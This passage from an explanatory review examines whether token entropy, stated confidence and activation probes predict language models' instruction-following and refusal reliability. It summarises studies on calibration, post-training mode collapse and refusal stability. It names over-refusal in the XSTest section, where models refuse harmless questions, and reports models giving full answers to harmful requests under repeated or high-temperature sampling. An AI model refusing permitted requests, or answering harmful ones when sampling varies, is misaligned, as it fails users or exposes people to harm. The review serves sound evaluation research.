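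This entropy predicted with an AUROC of 0.963 whether most of the replies broke the rule, far above any result in the IFEval tests. Arana and colleagues grouped replies to multiple-choice questions and arithmetic problems by their final answer, and there the same method reached only 0.656 and 0.680, respectively.

The high score is of limited use because the program that sorts the replies has already found the violations, so an operator could return a reply that passed. The result also rests on only about 30 failures, since GPT-4o satisfied every constraint and the other three models satisfied 67% each. It also depends on models breaking a rule in only some of their replies, because this entropy can't reveal a rule that a model breaks every time.

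Arana and colleagues did find consistent errors when they combined all three kinds of task. Of the 421 cases in which the five answers agreed, 40 (9.5%) were wrong. Of the 99 cases with some disagreement, 61 were wrong. Disagreement was a good sign of error, but a system that relied on it would have missed 40 of the 101 errors. These figures mix rule-following with questions of fact and arithmetic, so the share of missed violations for rules alone may be quite different.

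### Newer models

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. It used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For each model, it took 1,200 prompts from IFEval++, a collection of variants of IFEval's prompts, half of which the model had followed. It tried to predict the outcome before the model wrote anything, so it tested the perplexity of the prompt, not the reply. The AUROCs were as follows:

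| Signal | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.757 | 0.759 |

With 600 prompts on each side, a useless signal would usually score between about 0.47 and 0.53. Prompt perplexity stays within that range for both models, so instructions in familiar language were no more likely to be followed than unusually worded ones. Stated confidence did slightly better than chance on one model. Here the models were asked specifically about following the prompt, so the vague wording in Heo and colleagues' experiment can't be the only reason stated confidence works badly.

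The probes did clearly better after training on only 200 successes and 200 failures per model, but an AUROC of 0.76 is still modest. If the scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that catches 90% of the violations also flags about 61% of the replies that followed the instruction. The true AUROC may be a little lower, since the reported scores come from whichever layer did best on the same 1,200 prompts. The paper calls the probes far from reliable.

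Nobody appears to have published results on how well the entropy of a reply predicts success on IFEval for models from 2025 or 2026. Outsiders can't run that test on most of the leading models because they no longer return token probabilities, and IFEval is now too easy to make the test informative. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* reports that GPT-5 scores 95.9% on IFEval, or about 22 failures in 541 prompts. With so few failures, a signal with no predictive value could score from 0.38 to 0.62 by luck. A fair test on current models would need harder instructions or many more prompts.

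Heo and colleagues' results therefore may not hold for today's models. A stronger model might adjust its probabilities more completely to an instruction, and violations would then have noticeably higher perplexity. No published result supports this conjecture so far.

### What a model's activations add

The success of probes shows that a model's internal state can contain information about adherence that perplexity and stated confidence miss. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) examined how far this information generalizes in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, a companion paper from Apple. Their probes used activations from before the model had written anything to predict whether its reply would follow the instruction.

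The AUROC was 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks missing from the training data, so a probe trained on résumés and letters, for example, could still be useful for blog posts with the same kinds of instruction. On instruction types missing from the training data, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.56, close to guessing. A company would therefore need labelled successes and failures for each kind of rule it cares about. Those labels are easy to get for a word limit, but a probe is unnecessary there because a program can count the words. A probe might be worth having for a rule such as "don't give legal advice", but people would have to label the examples, and neither Apple paper tested rules of that kind.

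A linear probe defines a direction in activation space that separates successes from failures. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues also moved prompts' activations along this direction, toward the "success" side. This raised the rate of adherence by 2 to 6 percentage points, more than random changes did, without making the replies worse, so the direction has some influence on what the model writes. It was related more to how a prompt was phrased than to how difficult the task or instruction was, so it may partly reflect which wordings work well for a given model.

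Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, reach a different conclusion about timing. They trained probes on nine kinds of constraint, from word counts and JSON to sentiment and formality, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Probe accuracy stayed near chance (0.5) until the reply began, then rose to between 0.85 and 0.95. Rocchetti and Ferrara infer that models monitor constraints as they write and do little planning beforehand.

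That contradicts both the companion paper and the Qwen probes, which predicted success from the prompt alone. The difference may come from how Rocchetti and Ferrara built their data. Some of their replies came from existing datasets, and in their examples the sentence "The rent is too high" is a correct reply when the word "house" is forbidden and an incorrect one when it is required. In models like these, the activations at any point depend only on the text up to that point. If an experimenter attaches a good reply and a bad one to the same prompt, the activations before the reply are identical, and no probe can tell the two cases apart. The design would then produce a score of 0.5 even if models did plan ahead. High accuracy during the reply may only show that a probe can detect a violation in text the model is processing.

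The two groups agree that there is no general signal. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained one probe on all nine constraints together, and it did worse than most of the specialised probes. Specialised probes sometimes worked for related constraints. In Llama, for example, a probe trained to detect whether a text was on topic was 78 to 87% accurate on sentiment and on forbidden words. But most specialised probes lost little accuracy when the researchers removed from the activations the information that the general probe used. In Qwen, the patterns that the probes relied on were often stronger in text written without any instruction, so they may reflect ordinary features of language rather than rule-following.

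If there is no common internal state of "following the rules", a single number computed from the output probabilities is unlikely to measure rule-following.

### When software enforces the format

Constrained decoding, which forces a model to produce a given format such as JSON, shows that output can follow a rule regardless of how certain the model is. At every step, software sets the probability of each token that would break the format to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and selects the next token from those that remain.

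Suppose a model is told to answer in JSON and gives a probability of 0.85 to "The", 0.10 to "Sure" and 0.05 to an opening brace, the only one of the three that can start a JSON object. Without intervention, it would start correctly about one time in twenty. The entropy of these probabilities is 0.75 bits, and the brace's low probability makes the correct reply look doubtful. If software enforcing a JSON grammar removes the other two tokens, the model starts correctly every time. The brace then has a probability of 1 and the entropy is zero, but this certainty comes from the grammar. Neither entropy value measures how well the model itself follows the instruction to write JSON.

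Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, measured how such a grammar affects probabilities and answers in eleven open models. For the probabilities, they took questions about short passages that a model answered correctly in free text but incorrectly in JSON, and compared the probability of the answer's first token in each format. They describe it as significantly lower in JSON and conclude that the grammar pushes models away from their preferred wording. But on their chart, the probability appears to be lower for only about seven of the eleven models, falling for instance from 80.7% to 75.9% for the instruction-tuned Llama model, and higher for the other four. Since the comparison includes only cases in which JSON led to an error, it also can't show how often a grammar lowers confidence in general.

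The effect on other instructions was larger. When a JSON grammar ensured perfect adherence to the format, all six tuned models satisfied fewer of IFEval's instructions than they did in free text. The tuned Llama model's rate fell from 84.1% to 52.6%. Part of the drop may come from rules that the models could no longer obey, because some of IFEval's rules, such as putting the whole reply in quotation marks, clash with a JSON wrapper.

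Accuracy depends heavily on whether the prompt describes the required format. Untuned Mistral 7B correctly answered 71.5% of the questions about passages when the prompt also described the JSON format, and 4.6% when the grammar imposed that format but the prompt was written for free text.

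## Why do trained assistants produce low-entropy output?

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant by training it further to favour some responses over others. This training makes the favoured responses more probable and so lowers entropy, whether or not those responses are right. An assistant's low entropy therefore comes partly from its training, much as the zero entropy of a brace required by a JSON grammar comes from the grammar.

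### How training concentrates probability

This further training has up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses, one of which a person or another model has rated higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses them to train a second model to score responses. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of those that pass.

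Supervised fine-tuning lowers entropy when the examples resemble one another. Its loss, the average negative log-probability of the examples, is lowest when the model's distribution matches theirs. If the examples use five opening words equally often, a model that learns them perfectly has 2.3 bits of entropy at the first word. If they all start with the same word, the entropy there is zero. The model will also learn a mistake that every example shares, and its entropy will be just as low when it repeats that mistake.

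Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize its average reward, which includes no term for variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to this objective. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.4 and answer B with probability 0.1, both correct, and wrong answers share the other 0.5. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, so the average reward is 0.5. If each answer has its own logit, a basic training step raises that logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward above the average, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for B. A therefore becomes even more likely relative to B, although both earned the same reward. The step would be the same if the scoring program had marked A correct by mistake.

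Many methods add a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the distribution that best balances reward R against this penalty:

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Training therefore shifts the log-odds between any two responses by the difference in their rewards divided by β. If two responses start at 50% each and have rewards of 1 and 0, then with β = 0.2 the log-odds shift by 5. The first response ends at 99.3%, and entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.06. If one response follows a rule and the other breaks it, the model's margin becomes 5 or −5, depending on which response has the higher reward.

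According to this formula, two equally rewarded responses keep their original ratio, so variety among good answers should survive. But a model may be unable to represent that ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained toy models that choose each token based only on the previous one. With a weak penalty, 99.6% of their outputs were valid on average, but entropy fell towards zero. Their distribution was also far from the target, at 0.70 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Low entropy accompanied near-perfect adherence here because the reward checked the same rule that the experiment measured.

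Training can change entropy even when the reward contains no information. Some training methods cap how far each update can move a token's probability. With such a cap and random rewards, training mainly changes entropy, according to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, cite evidence that these caps push entropy down under random rewards.

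### Certainty on questions the model cannot solve

Lower entropy doesn't seem to come only from learning right answers, since that should reduce entropy little on questions a model can't solve. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They drew 256 responses per problem before and after reinforcement learning and measured the entropy of the final answers. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on problems the base model almost never solved, where the models often settled on a wrong answer.

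The smaller model's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts barely changed, from 97.2% to 97.0%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which compares the model's answers to the same problem with each other. If the model writes eight answers and all are wrong, none scores higher than the others, so the problem has no effect on the update. Easier problems then determine the update, which can also change the model's answers to the hard problem.

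They also report that some hard problems became harder after training. The smaller base model solved 18 of the test problems between one and four times in 256 attempts, and after training it never solved three of these. This is weak evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 1 in 256 on a problem has a 37% chance of failing all of another 256 attempts. The evidence for the drop in entropy is stronger, and it means that agreement among a model's answers is least trustworthy on the problems it is worst at.

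Distillation, which trains a model on another model's responses, had mixed effects. When the teacher's solutions covered only problems that the small model could already sometimes solve, the small model's success rate fell to zero on seven of the 18 hard problems. With a much larger set of solutions, which probably added new knowledge, it fell to zero on only two. Kim and colleagues measured success rates for these models, so the comparison doesn't show whether distillation lowers entropy in the same way.

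### Ten samples, one answer

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) found that estimating uncertainty from repeated samples often fails on trained assistants because their replies are too alike, an effect called response homogenization. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group.

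Semantic entropy is zero on every question where the sampled answers all have the same meaning, so its AUROC for detecting errors on these questions was 0.500, the same as guessing. Any other detector that relies on differences between samples, including one for jailbreaks, would also do no better than guessing. Token entropy still varied on these questions, but its AUROC of 0.603 was only slightly better than guessing.

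Training causes much of the low entropy, as comparisons between base models and their trained versions show. The base version of Qwen3-14B gave ten samples that formed a single group on 1.0% of the first 200 questions, and the trained version did so on 28.5%. The average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58. Other assistants changed far less. Their single-group rates were 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tulu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B with a different training recipe.

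The percentages depend heavily on how one groups the answers. Liu's main method compares pairs of neighbouring characters and merges two answers if they share at least 40% of these pairs. This groups "It is legal" with "It is illegal", which share 75%. Grouping by embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, raises the rate from 40% to 79%. On the 200-question subset, a stricter test of whether each answer implies the other gives 6 to 9%, against 28.5% for the character method. Longer answers also look more varied. On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 tokens to 200 cut the rate from 32% to 8%. The contrast between base and trained Qwen is more informative than any of these figures alone, because the method was the same for both.

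Liu attributes the effect mainly to DPO. In one family of models, the number of single-group questions, out of 200, rose from zero in the base model to three (1.5%) after supervised fine-tuning and eight (4.0%) after DPO. But the average number of groups fell about equally at the two stages, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01, so the evidence for singling out DPO is weak.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the stage at which models lose variety depends on the training data. They followed several versions of Olmo 3, an open model, through training and measured how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning. The version trained on reasoning traces from two teacher models lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and another 4% during DPO. A version trained on more varied examples lost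 38% and then 23% in the same two stages. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. Turning off the reasoning traces didn't restore the lost variety.

All of Liu's questions concern facts, not rules. For a refusal policy, ten identical refusals may be exactly what a developer wants.

### A topic settled before the first token

Training also affects how early the content of a reply is settled. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave base and trained models eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. For every prompt, the trained models' replies concentrated on fewer topics. Asvin G. and Lindsey call this an implicit commitment, made before the first word of the reply.

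The concentration of topics alone doesn't show when the model chooses a topic, but an experiment on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's stored activations gives more direct evidence. The researchers let the model answer an open prompt, then asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Before the model replied, they replaced the activations stored for the user's prompt with those from a prompt about a specific topic, such as haggis. In all eight subject areas, this could make the model wrongly say that it had not written the start of its answer. The prompt's activations therefore seem to contain information about the intended topic, which the model compares with its answer when asked.

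They also tested what happens when a reply starts on another topic. They placed a few words such as "Haggis is" at the start of the reply, after either "Describe haggis" or the open prompt about food. The trained model's token entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open prompt in all eight areas, probably because the opening departed from the topic the model would have chosen. The base model showed the reverse pattern, which suggests that the trained model's result wasn't simply due to open prompts leaving more room for uncertainty. The fixed opening may have narrowed a question that was otherwise wide open for the base model.

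More generally, models had lower entropy on text they had written themselves. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median token entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. When five assistants processed one another's replies to the same 20 prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. An internal representation of how surprising the latest token was may partly explain the effect. Artificially raising this representation also raised output entropy.

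None of these experiments involved rules, but they suggest why a reply that breaks a rule can have low entropy. If a model tends to break a rule in its usual style and on its intended topic, the whole reply is consistent with what it would normally write. A reply that follows the rule in another model's words could have higher entropy.

### Lower per token, sometimes higher in total

Cheng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning reorganises uncertainty rather than merely reducing it. Fine-tuning still reduced uncertainty per token in all twelve of their combinations of model and task, shrinking the effective number of choices by 4% to 80%.

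Total entropy fell in ten of the twelve. Both exceptions were in story writing. Gemma 3 12B's total rose by 29%, from 692 to 892 nats, because longer stories more than offset the lower entropy per token. Qwen3-8B's total rose by 2%, which is within the margin of error.

Training also changed how uncertainty was distributed. In base models, longer outputs usually had less entropy per token, a sign of repetition. Training weakened or reversed that tendency in 11 of the 12 combinations. After training, differences in meaning between outputs also rose more steeply with entropy per token, nearly three times as steeply in Cheng and colleagues' statistical model. The remaining uncertainty in a trained model may therefore be more about content and less about wording.

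Trained assistants tend to produce low-entropy output, so a high-entropy reply is more interesting from an assistant than from a base model, but a low-entropy reply is no safer. Even with entropy per token and length held equal, trained models produced less varied meanings than base models.

### Calibration before and after training

A model could lose entropy and stay well calibrated if its accuracy rose to match its certainty. Early evidence suggested that preference training upset this balance by acting roughly like a lower temperature, sharpening the probabilities without much changing their order. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an RLHF model looked very miscalibrated, but sampling it at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tasks. For a choice between two answers, that temperature turns a probability of 99% into 86%.

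Later studies disagree about which training stage harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, harmed it significantly and that RLHF added little further harm. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also found overconfidence after instruction tuning, regardless of the dataset. Nakkiran and colleagues instead found the harm after DPO. They point out that the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, which is not true of DPO's loss.

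*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased calibration error by 13.1%, and the chat format added another 2.7%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to benchmarks. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a confident guess can only raise the score.

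Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can also make a model's probabilities less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared the probabilities of its correct and incorrect responses. Both rose, and the gap between them narrowed. The gap shrank further when they pushed entropy down, and training that kept entropy higher reduced the problem. They describe this as miscalibration, but a narrower gap also suggests that the model ranks correct responses above incorrect ones less reliably, which changing the temperature can't fix.

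The available evidence on current commercial assistants is about stated confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions three times each and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The questions ranged from calculations to facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01.

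| Respondent | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The best assistants did about as well as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Preference training evidently doesn't rule out good calibration, at least in the confidence a model states. But accuracy didn't guarantee good calibration. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 70% of the time, but their calibration errors were 0.083 and 0.198.

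ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that five models scored worse than 0.1875, the result of guessing at random and always stating 25%. That baseline is misleading, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. The calibration errors are a better guide here, and for the five models they range from 0.124 to 0.344.

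The benchmark includes no GPT-6 model and no questions about rules. It also doesn't measure output probabilities, so a model's good score doesn't show that its low entropy is trustworthy.

### Does lower entropy mean fewer violations?

Training could lower entropy by removing rule violations, which would make low entropy a fair sign of dependability, or by removing different ways of following the same rule. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes this point about reasoning problems, where falling entropy can mean fewer errors, less varied wording or the loss of correct solutions, and a single overall figure doesn't show which has happened.

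Karouzos and colleagues tested how much of the drop in variety after training comes from removing replies that violate instructions. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, they measured variety among all 16 replies to a prompt and then only among those that satisfied the instructions. Among the satisfactory replies, 83.4% of the drop remained, so removing violations explains only about a sixth of it. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained. These figures measure differences in meaning, not entropy, and some IFEval prompts overlapped with the training data. They are still the closest available evidence on what instruction-following models lose when their outputs become more alike.

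Jin and colleagues also tracked IFEval scores while training their model on mathematics. The rank correlation between entropy and the average IFEval score was 0.63, so the model tended to follow fewer instructions when its entropy was lower. On a coding benchmark the correlation was −0.89, so lower entropy went with better results. Neither correlation shows that entropy caused the change, since long training on mathematics could lower entropy and separately erode instruction-following. But because the two correlations have opposite signs, a drop in entropy during training can't replace a test of adherence. The model could also improve without low entropy. When the researchers kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose, and ended higher than without this control.

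Low entropy is better evidence of dependability when developers rewarded the rule and users' prompts resemble those in training. Even then, it reveals little about how the model responds to other wordings. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2's base and chat versions on paraphrased questions and found the chat version more sensitive to wording, measured as the share of variation in answers that came from differences between paraphrases. That share can rise simply because answers to any one wording vary less, so it doesn't prove that the chat model's answers shifted more. But it does mean that repeating a single prompt reveals a smaller share of the variation in an assistant's answers.

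## How stable are refusals, and can models predict them?

Under a refusal policy, a model should refuse a dangerous request every time. Small open models come close to this on most harmful requests, but for about one request in four, the kind of response changes with the sampling settings. Some larger models can predict their own refusals well, while others make wrong predictions with high confidence.

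These findings rest on two measurements, stated confidence and sampling stability, which is how often repeated responses to a prompt agree. Few studies have measured token entropy at the point of refusal, and the most detailed one suggests that this entropy depends heavily on the refusal's wording.

### Twenty responses to each harmful request

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to the same harmful request when sampled repeatedly. (The study first appeared in December 2025, and Larsen revised it in October 2026.) The 876 requests came from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and contained no jailbreaks. Each model responded to each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each response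 as a refusal, a partial answer (limited information with warnings) or a full answer.

Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) is the share of responses with the most common label:

SSI = (number of responses with the most common label) / 20

For example, 12 refusals, five partial answers and three full answers give an SSI of 0.6. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree. A looser measure, the flip rate, counts every prompt with at least one differing label.

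| Model | Responses that were refusals | Flip rate, all settings | Unstable prompts | Flip rate at temperature 0 | Flip rate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Instability rose with temperature in all four models, but most prompts kept the same label even at temperature 1. At temperature 0 a model always picks its most probable token, so every seed should produce the same text. But Llama gave five identical responses to only 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 to only 17.6%. This variation probably comes from small rounding differences in how graphics chips do the arithmetic. Most of the differences were in wording and didn't change the label, which varied on only 9.2%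 of prompts for Qwen 2.5.

Unstable prompts were concentrated in areas where the rule itself is unclear. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A model may have learned no clear rule about quoting a song or a page of a novel. If so, its changing responses don't show weak adherence to a rule. The category figures are approximate because Larsen assigned categories by keyword. The figures for copyright, hacking and misinformation alone add up to about 132 unstable prompts, but the highest total in the study is about 125, so some prompts may count in more than one category.

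The wording of a request also helped predict instability. Requests with words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to get more stable responses, while requests several sentences long tended to get less stable ones. A simple classifier that used only features like these, without access to the model, identified unstable prompts with an AUROC of 0.73.

### How much of the instability comes from the judge

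Some flips come from the judge, the model that labels the responses. Larsen also had Llama 3.1 70B label the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.62, because most responses were refusals and two judges would often agree on those by chance. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error doesn't account for the whole drop, because discarding disputed responses also discards some real changes in the models' behaviour.

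Identical responses test the judge more cleanly, since any difference in their labels must come from the judge. Among prompts with five identical responses at temperature 0, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels for one of Llama's 643 prompts and nine of Qwen 2.5's 154. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

The flip rate is very sensitive to labelling errors, because a prompt counts as flipping if just one of its 20 labels differs from the rest. If a judge mislabelled 1% of responses at random, about 18% of perfectly stable prompts would appear to flip. Real errors probably cluster on ambiguous responses, so their effect should be smaller. The share of unstable prompts is less sensitive to these errors, because it takes at least five wrong labels to push a perfectly stable prompt below 0.8.

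How partial answers are counted matters even more. The average flip rate over the four models was 24.9%, but it falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as full answers and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. More than half of the flips therefore involve only refusals and partial answers. Whether these are lapses depends on the policy. A developer who allows general safety information on a dangerous topic might accept both responses, while one who forbids any discussion of it would count every partial answer as a violation.

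### Stable models that refuse less

Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of the four models but refused harmful requests least often. About 7% of its responses were full answers and 14.4% were partial answers, compared with about 1% and 6.5% for Qwen 3 8B, which refused most often but was less stable. Choosing Gemma over Qwen 3 for its stability would therefore mean getting more full answers to harmful requests.

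Gemma is stable partly because it consistently fails to refuse some prompts. All 20 of its responses received the same label on 81.6% of prompts, but only 78.5% of its responses overall were refusals. So on at least 3.1% of prompts, or about 27, it must have given 20 partial answers or 20 full ones. Each of these prompts has an SSI of 1, the same as a prompt with 20 refusals.

Larsen counted 454 combinations of model and prompt with at least one full answer, out of 3,504. The 11.4% flip rate means that about 399 of those 454 also had a refusal or partial answer, which leaves about 55 in which the model answered the harmful request in full every time. Like entropy, SSI doesn't distinguish these cases from consistent refusals, because neither measure depends on which label is in the majority.

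Four models are too few to show that stability and refusal generally conflict. But within each model, prompts that drew more full answers were less stable, with rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70. This is partly because, in a model that usually refuses, a prompt with any full answers will usually have mixed labels. Mixed responses to a harmful request are still a useful warning. Uniform responses are reassuring only if they are refusals, and even 20 refusals can't rule out a rare violation.

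### Newer models at higher temperatures

Refusals also weaken at high temperature in newer models. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 12B, on 2,650 prompts. For each prompt that a model refused at temperature 0, they sampled ten more responses at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of these responses were still refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts produced at least one coherent response that was not a refusal.

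The lost refusals seem to cluster on certain prompts. If every response had the same independent 91.9% chance of being a refusal, about 57% of prompts would lose at least one refusal in ten responses. Incoherent text explains part of the gap between this figure and the observed one, since it counts as a lost refusal but not as a coherent response. The rest of the gap suggests that many refusals are very stable while others are easily lost, as Larsen found at ordinary temperatures.

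A temperature of 2 is far above what most applications use. About half of the 2,650 prompts were harmless requests that a model should answer, so losing some of the refusals was an improvement. The study measures how consistently a model gives its default response, whether or not that response is right.

### Entropy at the first word of a refusal

Refusals often start the same way. When Howard and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on one set of harmful requests, 87 of its 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". A stock opening gives the first token very low entropy, but a study that varied the opening shows that this low entropy may reveal little about safety.

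In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 responses to harmful requests. In one version of the training data, each response to a harmful request began with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot", and then explained the danger. In another, Kim and Kim deleted the standard refusal and kept the explanation. They then measured the entropy of the first token of the models' responses to 250 AdvBench requests.

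Llama 3.1 8B had an average first-token entropy of 0.04 after training with the standard refusal and 1.11 after training without it, but both versions answered 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests. In the other three models, entropy was 0.01 to 0.02 with the standard refusal and 0.62 to 0.82 without it, while the two versions' rates of harmful compliance differed by at most three percentage points. The two versions also did about equally well on jailbreak prompts.

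A refusal that opens with an explanation, unlike a standard refusal, can start with "It is illegal", "Counterfeiting money" or many other phrases, so the first word is uncertain even if every likely continuation declines the request.

On a second set of harmful requests, the low-entropy versions of two models did somewhat better. The Llama version with the standard refusal answered 2% of the requests, and the version without it answered 6%. For Mistral, the figures were 0% and 6%. When GPT-5.1 judged the responses instead of Llama 3.3 70B, the gap shrank to two points for Llama and disappeared for Mistral.

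The difference was clearer in false refusals. Kim and Kim used XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Llama answered 39% of these questions after training with the standard refusal and 71% after training without it. The version trained with the standard refusal was wrong more often even though its average first-token entropy on these questions was lower, at 0.25 compared with 0.84.

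A fixed opening seems to cause much of this. When Kim and Kim added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every explanation, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless questions, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. They conclude that stock openings encourage a model to associate a particular response with superficial features of the request. They also inspected 79 XSTest questions to see which words most influenced the entropy of the first token. Alarming words had the most influence in 48 of the questions for the standard-refusal version, and in none for the version that had learned only explanations.

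All of these responses were generated at temperature 0, so the 2% figures don't show how often a sampled response would have differed. First-token entropy also isn't the same as the entropy of the eventual outcome. The experiment does show that first-token entropy can differ greatly without a difference in safety.

*Safety Instincts* (2025) seems to offer stronger evidence that low entropy signals safe behavior. It found low token entropy throughout safe refusals and higher, more variable entropy in unsafe responses. Tokens that described a risk had the lowest entropy, and tokens that expressed willingness to help had the highest. But ordinary helpful answers can have high entropy too. In Kim and Kim's Llama model with the standard refusal, first-token entropy averaged 0.62 on ordinary requests and 0.04 on harmful ones. Higher entropy may therefore show only that a model is answering, whether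 or not it should have refused.

### What the first-token probabilities add

The first-token probabilities are more informative than their entropy, because they show whether the likely word is "Sorry" or "Sure".

*Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) used these probabilities to sort about 3,000 chats into refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary conversation. Its classifier compared each chat's first-token log-probabilities with those of the three most similar chats. Across seven models, the classifier's F1 score for refusals was between 0.987 and 0.999, where 1 means finding every refusal with no false alarms. It worked even for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens.

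The method may also detect refusals that come from a system prompt. When Kainan and Zychlinski asked small models for a Black Forest cake recipe, a system prompt that forbade the recipe moved the first-token probabilities closer to those of the refusals. They say other experiments of this kind gave similar results.

However, they labelled chats by the source of the prompt rather than by the model's reply, so any chat ending in an AdvBench request counted as a refusal, even if the model would have answered it. The high scores therefore show that models start their replies differently on harmful and ordinary requests, but not that the first token predicts which harmful requests a model will answer. Some requests with missing material, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below, also landed near the refusals, because the models could only say they couldn't help.

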